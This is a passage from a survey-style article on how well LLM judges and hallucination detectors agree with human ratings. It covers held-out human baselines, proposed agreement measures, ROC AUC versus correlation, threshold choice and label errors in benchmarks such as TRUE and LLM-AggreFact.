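| Content adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| What changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
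| Why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The judge is behind the held-out human in all nine rows, though the gap is only 0.03 for "why" and is not statistically significant for readability. The usual comparison, between the first two columns of figures, would put the judge ahead of people on both.

The baseline works less well for the code summaries because they have only three raters. A held-out person is compared with the median of two ratings, which still contains a lot of chance error, while the judge is compared with the median of three. In the earlier example with averages, a person would score 0.58 against two others, and an equally good judge would score 0.61 against three. With six raters, the difference is only about 0.01. He and colleagues say the baseline needs at least four raters. This bias favours the judge, so it can't explain why GPT-4-turbo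 fell behind overall.

### A person in the judge's role

When all three raters gave different scores for content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo still seemed to do better than the held-out human. Its alpha with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, compared with 0.02 and −0.02 for the human.

Much of the judge's lead over the held-out human comes from how the researchers picked these summaries. Suppose three people rate a summary 2, 3 and 4. The researchers compare the judge's rating with the median, 3. They compare the 2 with 3.5, the median of the other two ratings, and the 4 with 2.5. The lower a person's rating, the higher the target, so the held-out human does badly on such summaries however good the raters are.

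To measure this effect, He and colleagues treated each human rater in turn as the judge. They used the other two raters' scores both to decide which summaries were disputed and as the ratings the judge had to match. On the disputed summaries, the human judge beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo beat the baseline by less, 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python, so its lead is not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do. These figures are also imprecise, because all three raters differed on only 23 Java and 68 Python summaries.

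The commit messages give better evidence, because they have six raters and far more disputed texts. For "why", the ratings of 200 messages differed by two points or more. On these, GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with one another was 0.40. The held-out human's alpha was 0.57, so GPT-4's lead over it was 0.06 and no longer significant. When the researchers used three raters to identify the disputed messages and the other three for the comparison, the lead was 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small significant lead of 0.07 when they compared it with single raters instead of medians, but they still used the same raters to pick the disputed messages.

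Sorting texts by agreement can also make a judge look worse. On unanimous commit messages, the held-out human has an alpha of 1.00 by definition. When only the other five raters' scores were used for sorting, the held-out human's alpha fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still scored significantly lower than the human, but part of the gap between them on unanimous texts, including those in the Elangovan study, comes from the sorting.

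### Three newer models

He and colleagues then gave the same tasks and prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Claude agreed with the median better than the original judge did on four of the nine sets of ratings, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 each did so on two. All three did better than GPT-4 on "what" (0.45 to 0.54, against 0.41) and worse on "why" (0.60 to 0.64, against 0.75). None reached the held-out human's overall figure on any of the nine sets.

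This result is surprising for models several generations newer, but the comparison slightly favoured the original judges. The original studies had chosen their best judge from several candidates using the same human ratings, and the newer models were run with that judge's prompt. A judge can also get a low alpha by using the scale differently from the human raters, as Mistral probably did when scoring coherence on SummEval. GPT-5.5's alpha of −0.01 on the conciseness of Java summaries could reflect a different standard for a 5. The results show that the newer models don't consistently reproduce people's scores better, but they don't show whether the newer models rank the texts better.

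CodeVisionary, in which several copies of a smaller model rate a text and then negotiate a score, was a partial exception to the human lead. It reached 0.52 on readability, compared with 0.40 for the held-out human. The difference was not significant in the main analysis, but it was in a check that compared both with the same eight raters.

In place of one coefficient, He and colleagues would have researchers report the judge's agreement next to the held-out human's, for each level of human agreement. When a single figure is necessary, they propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each text, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings and D the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's. Let D₀ be the distance for a scorer that ignores the text and picks ratings at random, as often as people use them. Each text has a weight w of D₀ − C, or 0 if that is negative,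 and

HCA = Σ w(D₀ − D) / Σ w(D₀ − C)

A score of 0 means the judge is no closer to people than the random scorer is, and 1 means it is as close to them as they are to one another. Suppose all five ratings are equally common, three people rate a text 5, and the judge gives it a 4. The distance between the people (C) is 0, the judge's distance from them (D) is 1, and the random scorer's average distance from them (D₀) is 2, so the judge scores 0.5. Texts on which people agree no better than chance are excluded. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on "why" and 0.75 on "what", and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.76 and 0.79.

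HCA also has a selection problem. It gives more weight to texts on which these particular raters happened to agree, so another person drawn from the same group would probably score below 1.

### When several ratings are right

A held-out human rater is a good standard if each text has one right rating and people miss it by chance. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that a text may have several right ratings. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this "rating indeterminacy". For example, somebody may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers to whether a comment is toxic, but most rating forms allow only one. Two people with the same view can then give different answers, and a judge may settle such cases differently from people.

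Guerdan and colleagues tested five judges on Civil Comments, a collection of comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data contain only one answer per rater, so the researchers had to assume how many of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the majority answer. The researchers then imagined a website that blocks any comment that at least half of the raters would accept calling toxic. Sonnet was still the best judge of which comments to block if none of the raters who gave other answers would also have accepted "toxic". If 30% of them would have, Sonnet made the right decision on 55% of comments and Mistral Small on 84%.

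The result depends on an assumption that nobody has checked with the raters. To support the assumption, Guerdan and colleagues note that the answers of Sonnet and Mistral Small, the two judges closest to people, implied shares of 32% and 44%. But the other three judges' answers implied only 4% to 11%.

One remedy is to have people and judges mark every rating they consider reasonable. A researcher would then report how much the share of people accepting each rating differs from the judge's, and how often people's ratings and the judge's would lead to the same decision. If most raters of a code summary would accept either 3 or 4 for conciseness, a judge that gave it a 3 would get credit even if the raters would all have chosen 4 when allowed only one rating. A cheaper option is to add a "maybe" to yes-or-no questions. In simulations, one rating per text with "maybe" as an option was as useful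 for choosing a judge as three without it.

### A test with a pass mark

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, wanted a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace a human rater. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 texts.
2. The researcher leaves one person out and checks, for each text, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining raters.
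3. The researcher calculates the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. The model wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves more money.
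5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test compares the model and the person with the same remaining raters, so neither has an easier target, and it does not single out disputed texts. Disagreement among raters makes the test harder to pass, because it is then less clear whether the model or the person is closer to the other raters. In the usual comparison, disagreement makes the model look better.

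A model can pass without being as good as a person. If an expert does at least as well as the model on 80% of texts and the model does at least as well as the expert on 65%, the model is 15 points behind. It still wins the comparison if the allowance is 20 points and there are enough texts.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten collections, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. On SummEval, none passed with instructions alone. When the prompt also included four rated examples, GPT-4o-mini won against an average of 77% of the experts and Gemini 1.5 Pro against 59%, in repeated samples of 100 ratings. The examples probably showed the models how the experts used the scale.

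Calderon and colleagues propose comparing judges by the model's share from step 3, averaged over the people left out. This average can mislead when one rating dominates. On SummEval, a small Mistral model had an average share of 0.62, higher than GPT-4o's 0.48, although its Pearson correlation with the experts was only 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues partly attribute this to lopsided ratings. A model that usually answers 5 will often match experts who do the same, even if it can't tell a good summary from a bad one.

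The test requires a record of who gave each rating, which the code summary data don't include. *AltRA-Test* (2026) introduces a version for datasets in which different people rate different texts. This version repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each text, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group stays about as high. About 100 texts are often enough. Models passed in about half of the cases tried, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

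### The spread across tasks

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 models rate over 70,000 items from 20 collections to measure how much the models' agreement with people depends on the task. On graded ratings, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with people averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.17 for Chinese-to-English translations from 2023 to 0.82 for step-by-step solutions to maths problems. For judgments in categories, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappa ranged from −0.24 for the safety of chatbot conversations to 0.84 for how well responses followed instructions.

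For some collections, they also estimated how well one person's ratings matched the combined ratings of all the raters. This is fairer than comparing people in pairs, but the combined ratings appear to include the person's own, which would raise the estimate of human agreement.

| Collection | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
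| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of chatbot replies (Topical Chat, graded) | 0.26 | 0.56 |

The QAGS figures are kappas and the others are Spearman correlations. GPT-4o's lead on recipes is plausible, since a judge with smaller random errors than a single person can match the average human rating more closely than that person does. On the chatbot replies, GPT-4o fell far short of a standard that people could meet. The best model also varied by dataset. On SummEval, Mixtral-8x22B reached 0.54 and GPT-4o 0.35. These models date from 2024, so the size of the spread may have changed.

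Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on graded ratings, all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts, the opposite of what Narayanan found on SummEval. But their comparison was between different collections, so the tasks may explain the difference. They suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, and warn that a judge can agree with people only because it shares their biases.

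## TRUE: scoring hallucination detectors by yes-or-no labels

A text is factually consistent if its source supports everything in it. Judging this is closer to answering a yes-or-no question than rating a code summary's conciseness is, since the choice between a 3 and a 4 for conciseness is partly a matter of taste. Researchers call programs that check factual consistency hallucination detectors.

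Researchers first tested hallucination detectors by correlation with human ratings, as they did other evaluators. Most detectors return a graded score, and some human ratings were graded too, such as SummEval's 1 to 5 for consistency. Researchers could correlate the two without choosing a cutoff below which to reject a text. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) gave another reason to prefer grades, arguing that a single label for a whole summary hides how many errors it contains and how much they matter.

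### FRANK and partial correlation

FRANK is a collection of 2,250 summaries of 500 news articles. Half of the articles come from the CNN and Daily Mail data and half from XSum, whose summaries are one sentence long. Three crowdworkers judged every summary sentence and named the type of any error, such as a wrong date or a claim that isn't in the article. Averaging the judgments gives each summary a score between 0 and 1.

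The workers found errors in 43% of the summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail half and 92% of those in the XSum half. A program could therefore give every CNN and Daily Mail summary a 1 and every XSum summary a 0, without checking any facts, and its scores would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.51 with yes-or-no labels for the summaries.

To prevent this, Pagnoni and colleagues used partial correlation. They subtracted the average evaluator score for summaries from the same system and dataset from each evaluator score, did the same with the human scores, and correlated the differences. The imaginary program would get no credit, because all its scores would become 0. The method measures nearly the same thing as an item-level correlation, but it pools the differences across all systems instead of calculating one correlation per system.

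The partial correlations were low. BERTScore, which compared each summary with the article, had the highest Pearson correlation, at 0.27. FactCC, a detector trained on artificial errors, reached 0.20, and ROUGE-1 reached 0.14. FactCC had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.30, and BERTScore had 0.24. FEQA generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the article. Its scores rose across the whole collection, but its Pearson correlation was 0.00 once the averages were removed.

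The subtraction also removes real differences in quality. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, BART made errors in 24% of its summaries and an older network in 75%, but a detector would get no credit for detecting that difference.

### Eleven datasets with one kind of label

Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, wanted to know how well detectors make decisions about single texts. They objected that earlier studies had mainly reported system-level correlations, although FRANK, the example they cite, had correlated scores on single summaries. Even so, readers can't work out from a correlation of 0.20 how many bad summaries FactCC would catch or how many good ones it would reject.

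TRUE converted the human judgments in 11 existing datasets to "consistent" or "inconsistent". Five contain summaries, three contain chatbot replies, two contain claims with evidence for or against them, and one contains paraphrases.

TRUE used some strict rules to convert existing annotations to yes-or-no labels. A SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5 for consistency, so one rated 5, 5 and 4 gets the same label as one rated 1, 1 and 1. A FRANK summary counts as consistent only if every sentence is, which makes longer summaries more likely to fail. If each sentence has a 10% chance of an error, independently of the others, 27% of three-sentence summaries will contain one. For the paraphrases, TRUE reused labels that record whether two sentences mean the same thing, so a sentence that only leaves something out is labelled inconsistent even though it may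 be consistent.

The share of consistent texts ranges from 10.2% in MNBM, a set of XSum summaries, to 81.6% in SummEval. These figures depend on the conversion rules as well as the quality of the texts. For example, counting a SummEval summary as consistent when two of the three experts gave it a 5 could only raise SummEval's share.

A "consistent" label also doesn't guarantee that a text is reliable. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 summaries made entirely of passages copied from news articles. They found a problem in 30.3%, but at most 5% had a wrong reference or a false link between passages, the two kinds of error that make a summary say something the article doesn't support. Most of the other flawed summaries were supported but unclear or misleading. If an article says "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple", a summary that says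 only "He eats an apple" is supported, but readers may take "he" to mean Jack.

### ROC AUC and the TRUE results

Honovich and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) instead of correlation. The curve plots the share of inconsistent texts a detector catches against the share of consistent texts it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random consistent text scores higher than a random inconsistent one, with a tie counting as half. A detector that scores texts at random gets 0.5, and one that separates the two groups completely gets 1.

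Suppose a detector gives three consistent texts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two inconsistent texts scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each consistent text with each inconsistent one gives six pairs. The consistent text scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUC is closely related to rank correlation. With yes-or-no labels, the pairs that people rank are exactly those with one consistent and one inconsistent text. Doubling the AUC and subtracting 1 therefore gives one of the versions of Kendall's tau that WMT used, in which pairs the evaluator scores equally add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator.

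Three of the 12 evaluators clearly outperformed the rest on average over nine of the datasets. A language model with 11 billion parameters, trained to decide whether one text implies another, had an AUC of 0.815. SummaC, which makes the same decision sentence by sentence, had 0.814, and Q², which generates questions and compares the answers, had 0.807. The next best was BARTScore at 0.722. Averaging the top three evaluators' scores for each text raised the AUC to 0.860, so they seem to make partly different mistakes.

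TRUE dropped FRANK's protection against mixed data. Its AUC pools the texts of all systems and, on FRANK, both news collections. A program that only recognised which collection a summary came from would have an AUC of about 0.77 on the full FRANK collection. In TRUE, FactCC had 0.764 on the FRANK data and a simple count of shared words had 0.761, so both scores may reflect little more than the difference between the two collections. The model with 11 billion parameters reached 0.894, which that difference alone can't explain.

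### How the share of bad texts changes a correlation

The main advantage of AUC is that it doesn't depend on how many texts are bad. Take a detector that gives only a yes or a no and is right about 90% of good texts and 90% of bad ones. Pearson's correlation between two yes-or-no lists is called phi:

φ = (a × d − b × c) / √[ (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) ]

Here a is the number of bad texts the detector flags, b the bad texts it passes, c the good texts it flags, and d the good texts it passes.

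| 1,000 texts | a | b | c | d | Phi | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 bad | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 100 bad | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The detector is equally good in both rows, so comparing phi across datasets would be misleading. With the label shares in TRUE, the same detector would have a phi of 0.72 on SummEval and 0.63 on MNBM.

This may also partly explain a result in FRANK, where FactCC's partial correlation was 0.36 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries but only 0.07 on XSum. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that FactCC misses the kind of error common in XSum, where systems add information from outside the article. But good summaries are also rare in XSum, and their rarity alone would lower a correlation of 0.36 to about 0.2 for a yes-or-no detector equally accurate on good and bad texts. The explanation from Pagnoni and colleagues could plausibly account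 for the rest of the drop.

However, the fall in phi reflects a drop in the share of the detector's warnings that are correct. When a tenth of the texts are bad, only half of the 180 texts it flags are bad, compared with nine in ten when half the texts are bad. This difference matters to an editor who has to check every warning, and the AUC doesn't show it.

### Choosing a pass mark

Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, also objects that AUC measures a detector over all possible pass marks, while its users have to pick one, usually without labelled texts of exactly the right kind. A detector may rank texts well and still be hard to use because its scores are higher on one kind of text than on another.

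Opitz tested this with 11 evaluators on nine of the TRUE datasets. For each dataset, he used the other eight to fit a curve that converts a detector's score into a probability that the text is consistent. He then labelled a text consistent if the probability exceeded 0.5 and measured the share of correct labels.

| Evaluator | Average AUC | Average accuracy | AUC on SummEval | Accuracy on SummEval |
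|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-billion-parameter model | 0.815 | 74.0% | 0.805 | 85.5% |
| SummaC | 0.814 | 73.6% | 0.817 | 82.6% |
| Q² | 0.807 | 75.0% | 0.788 | 86.2% |
| BARTScore | 0.722 | 58.2% | 0.735 | 22.0% |
| BERTScore | 0.714 | 58.9% | 0.772 | 21.3% |
| BLEU | 0.665 | 56.6% | 0.602 | 18.5% |

BERTScore is the clearest example. On SummEval its AUC was close to that of Q², but with a pass mark set on the other datasets it labelled only 21% of the summaries correctly. Labelling every summary consistent would have been correct for 82% of them.

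Opitz emphasises that Q² moved from third place to first, but this is weaker evidence because the top three are within 1.4 percentage points of one another. When he used kappa instead of accuracy and kept the best result from three ways of setting the threshold, Q² and the 11-billion-parameter model both scored 0.407.

Plain accuracy also depends on the share of inconsistent texts. BLEU ranked last on MNBM by AUC but second by accuracy, at 89.8%. Exactly 89.8% of MNBM texts are inconsistent, so BLEU could have got this figure by rejecting every text. Its 18.5% accuracy on SummEval, where 18.4% of the texts are inconsistent, fits the same explanation.

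Where the pass mark came from mattered more than the small differences among the leading evaluators. When Opitz fitted the curve on part of the same dataset, the 11 evaluators averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 64% when he fitted it on the other datasets. Labelling a few hundred of one's own texts may therefore improve accuracy more than switching to a slightly better evaluator.

### Balanced accuracy

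Balanced accuracy tests a detector at one pass mark without depending on the share of bad texts:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of consistent texts it passes + share of inconsistent texts it catches)

A detector that gives every text the same answer scores 0.5 on any dataset. The detector in the phi example scores 0.90 in both rows.

But an average of two rates can hide a large difference between them. Suppose 20% of a system's texts are inconsistent. One detector passes 90% of the consistent texts and flags 60% of the inconsistent ones, while another passes 60% and flags 90%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The first flags 20% of all texts, which happens to match the true error rate. The second flags 50%, so a developer who relied on it would think the system much worse than it is.

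Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, studied five detectors and found that some with equal balanced accuracy made different kinds of errors. On answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. A small specialised model had the same balanced accuracy, but its two rates were nearly the reverse. On summaries of media interviews, two detectors had equal balanced accuracy, but one's estimate of how much room systems had to improve was 12 points too low and the other's was 11 points too high. The direction of a detector's error also changed from one dataset to another, so a user can't know it in advance.

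Godbole and Jia reduced these errors by using human-labelled examples to choose a pass mark at which the detector estimated the error rate correctly. They recommend that developers report both rates. Their data covered at most six systems per dataset, which they considered too few for a reliable system-level correlation.

### Wrong labels and misleading ones

All these measures depend on the labels being correct. Honovich and colleagues checked 80 texts that all three leading detectors had misjudged and found that 35 were mislabelled. In a random sample of 100 texts, 10 were mislabelled. If a tenth of the labels in a balanced dataset were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of 0.90. The combined detector's average of 0.86 may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

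Research on question answering has a larger problem, because programs often supply the labels. The detector estimates whether a language model has made up an answer, for example from the model's uncertainty. To check the detector, researchers compare the answer with a short reference answer. Many use ROUGE-L and count the answer as hallucinated if it scores below a fixed threshold such as 0.3.

ROUGE-L penalises long answers. If a correct 20-word answer contains both words of a two-word reference, it covers the whole reference, but only a tenth of its own words match. ROUGE-L combines these two proportions into a score of 0.18, and the answer counts as a hallucination.

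*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six detectors on answers from two small language models, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. These are the AUCs for four of the detectors on Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
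| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times, moved from fourth place to first. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model found its own words, lost 31% of its score. (The study gives 45.9%, but divides the drop by the new score instead of the old one.)

Answer length could explain such a drop. If long answers tend to get the label "hallucinated" and a detector also reacts to length, the detector will agree with the labels whether or not the answers are true. In support of this, the study found that simple rules using answer length often did as well as the more complex detectors. However, on the Llama model's answers, the average AUC of perplexity rose slightly with the new labels, from 0.715 to 0.725.

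GPT-4o-mini's labels were closer to human judgements than ROUGE-L's, though they were also imperfect. Three people checked 200 answers, including many that GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE-L labelled differently. They confirmed 74% of the hallucinations marked by GPT-4o-mini and 40% of those marked by ROUGE-L.

### Two meanings of hallucination

However good the judge is, the labels still depend on how hallucination is defined. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two criteria. The faithfulness criterion counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains anything that the reference doesn't support. The correctness criterion counts it as one only if it contradicts the reference or makes a false claim. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is a hallucination by the first criterion but not by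 the second.

One person labelled 900 answers for correctness, consulting outside sources where necessary. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then compared these labels with those from programs, including seven language-model judges given prompts for each criterion. The table shows the total errors across the three models that produced the answers.

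| Source of labels | Correct answers marked as hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 54 | 58 |
| ROUGE-L, fitted pass mark | 63 | 195 |
| Model that tests whether the reference implies the answer | 468 | 6 |

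With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers. Changing the criterion removed most of these errors, so they were not due to a lack of ability. For GPT-5-mini, the researchers also varied prompt length and structure separately from the criterion, and only the criterion made a clear difference. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed much less, apparently because it applied even the faithfulness prompt more leniently.

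The last row is the most striking because its model is similar to the best single detector in TRUE, which did well there because the labels in those datasets record whether a source supports a text. Here, checking for that support gives the wrong result for almost every correct reply that adds a detail. Researchers usually want summaries to be faithful to the source, and Valjakka and colleagues don't recommend abandoning that criterion for summaries.

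ROUGE-L erred in the opposite direction to its errors in *The Illusion of Progress* because the pass marks were different. With a pass mark of 0.3, it rejected many correct answers, but with marks fitted to the human labels, which were between 0.03 and 0.07, it accepted many false ones.

### LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, now a common benchmark for texts that can be checked against a source. The benchmark combines 11 human-labelled datasets of summaries, chatbot answers and other claims, and most of these datasets are not in TRUE. A detector's leaderboard score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the 11 datasets, with each dataset weighted equally.

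In October 2025, *HalluGuard* (2025) reported an average score of 77.6 out of 100 for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model. In mid-November 2026, the top five systems on the leaderboard scored between 78.5 and 79.5, with nimble-v4-max first. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, then reported 79.51 for their company's commercial detector, which combines the answers of three models, and calculated 79.45 for nimble-v4-max.

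A lead of 0.06 is not evidence that one detector is better, and Hobbs and Hinson treat the two as tied. The 95% interval runs from 78.47 to 80.53. One of the 11 datasets, AggreFact-CNN, has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises the overall average by 0.08, which is more than the lead. Correctly classifying about 265 more supported claims in RAGTruth, the largest dataset, would have the same effect.

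GauntletScore's position depends on AggreFact-CNN, where it scored 76.5 and nimble-v4-max 67.6. Without that dataset, nimble-v4-max would lead by 80.6 to 79.8.

The detector with the higher average may also not suit every user. Over the 11 datasets, GauntletScore passed 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, passed 89% and caught 67%, which gave it a lower balanced accuracy of 77.9. If a tenth of a company's claims were unsupported, about 32% of GauntletScore's warnings would be correct, compared with 40% for the single model. The company would have to decide whether catching more errors was worth checking more false alarms.

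Yes-or-no labels can also be wrong or ambiguous. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets and three others. They had four language models look for doubtful labels, then checked 344 examples by hand. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all examples) and 159 examples that could reasonably be labelled either way (9.1%). After they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous examples, a specialised MiniCheck model fell from second to fifth place among nine detectors, behind three larger general-purpose models.

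The method may have favoured those larger models. Seo and colleagues checked by hand only the examples where a language model disagreed with the label, so errors that the models shared with the original raters stayed in the data. They excluded the four models used to find errors from the ranking, but similar models may still have benefited. Their estimate of the share of wrong labels is also more likely to be too low than too high.

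The corrections were especially large for AggreFact-CNN. Of the examples Seo and colleagues drew from it, 47 were originally labelled "unsupported", but the corrected set has only 21 such examples. GauntletScore therefore gained its lead on a dataset whose labels are among the most doubtful.

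## Factuality evaluators under controlled edits

A hallucination detector can match human labels without checking any facts. If summarisers make most of their mistakes when they reword an article rather than copy it, a program that only measures copying will give most of the bad summaries low scores. Comparing scores with human labels for such summaries won't distinguish this program from a real fact-checker. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing only one thing in a text, such as a date or the phrasing, and checking whether the score changes.

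Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set five conditions for an evaluator of factual consistency, of which human correlation is only one:

- boundedness: a summary's score lies between those of an unrelated summary and a human-written one
- sensitivity: the score falls as the number of errors rises
- robustness: this holds for different types of error
- generality: the other conditions hold for different kinds of text
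- human correlation: the scores follow human judgements of factual consistency

### Copying mistaken for accuracy

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared two detectors, FactCC and DAE, with density, the average length of the passages a summary copies from its article. Like the sentinel evaluators in translation, density does not use some of the information needed to judge a text properly. Yet on SummEval it correlated with the human consistency ratings about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC. The table gives each detector's Spearman correlations.

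| Detector | With human ratings | With density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

A good detector's scores should correlate somewhat with density, because copied text is more often accurate. But the human ratings correlate with density at only roughly 0.4, and so would a detector that reproduced them exactly. Even if half the variance in the ratings were error, correcting for it would raise the correlation to only about 0.54. DAE's correlation is 0.76, so it probably relies on copying more than the accuracy of copied text justifies.

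The evidence on chatbot replies is weaker. On one dataset, the evaluator USL-H had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with reply length. On another, its correlation with length was −0.21, so it doesn't simply reward long replies.

Durmus and colleagues also checked how often each measure ranked two SummEval systems in the same order as people did. Over all pairs, density was right 81% of the time, DAE 80% and FactCC 79%. Among systems that copied little but scored above 4.5 out of 5 for consistency, all three were right only 38% to 40% of the time. The narrow range of quality alone would push these figures towards 50%, not below it. But the group contains few systems, and their average human ratings are less than half a point apart, so the shortfall could be chance.

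They then trained a detector with a penalty for internal information that reveals density. It ordered 85% of all pairs and 59% of the difficult ones correctly, compared with 78% and 28% without the penalty. Since only the penalty differed, this is better evidence that reliance on copying had caused errors.

### Easy and hard summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six evaluators: SummaC, which was among the best detectors in *TRUE*; QuestEval, which generates and answers questions; UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models trained for such evaluation; and GPT-4o-mini, a language model prompted for a score.

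They first trained a small neural network on older datasets to predict human labels from surface features only, such as the word pairs and names a summary shares with its source, the proportion of new words in it, and how much shorter it is than the source. They then used the network to predict the labels in newer datasets, including most of LLM-AggreFact. They classed a summary as easy if the prediction was confident and correct, hard if it was confident but wrong, and medium otherwise.

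All six evaluators had their highest ROC AUC on the easy summaries. On the hard ones, it fell most sharply for QuestEval and SummaC and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

Wrong labels would cause some of this drop even for a perfect evaluator. Suppose 7% of labels are wrong, close to the rate Seo and colleagues found in a similar dataset, and the network predicts the correct label 70% of the time. Its prediction will usually differ from a wrong label, so about 15% of the summaries where prediction and label differ would be mislabelled, compared with 3% of the others. If both groups were balanced, a perfect evaluator's AUC would be 0.85 on the first and 0.97 on the second. The differences between evaluators are more informative than the drop itself, because all six were scored against the same labels.

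### Corrections and harmless rewrites

Ramprasad and Wallace next took summaries with known errors and paired each with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the faulty summaries without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing, using synonyms or reordering sentences. An evaluator that checks facts should score the corrected version higher than the faulty summary, and give the rewrites nearly the same score as the faulty summary.

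QuestEval and SummaC scores did not rise meaningfully after the corrections. Scores from SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore changed a lot under some of the rewrites meant to preserve meaning, sometimes more than under the corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite used a negative. In one example, the original said the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day, and the rewrite said the author did not realise it wasn't. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently gave the corrected texts higher scores while keeping its scores fairly steady under the rewrites. It may have had an advantage, because a related model judged which rewrites kept the meaning, and the researchers only spot-checked them.

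Another edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source. This raised most evaluators' scores, often by as much as correcting the errors did. Some gain is defensible, because an evaluator might reasonably measure the share of correct sentences, as FRANK's human scores do. If k of a summary's n sentences are wrong, correcting them raises this share by k/n, while adding a correct sentence raises it by k/[n(n + 1)]. For a three-sentence summary, the addition should therefore raise the score by only a quarter as much as the correction, so this measure can't explain gains of equal size.

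*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the test on summaries of stories, court judgments and computer science papers. UniEval again gave lower scores to rewrites with negatives. Scores from a larger version of MiniCheck changed very little overall, though it also had trouble with negatives.

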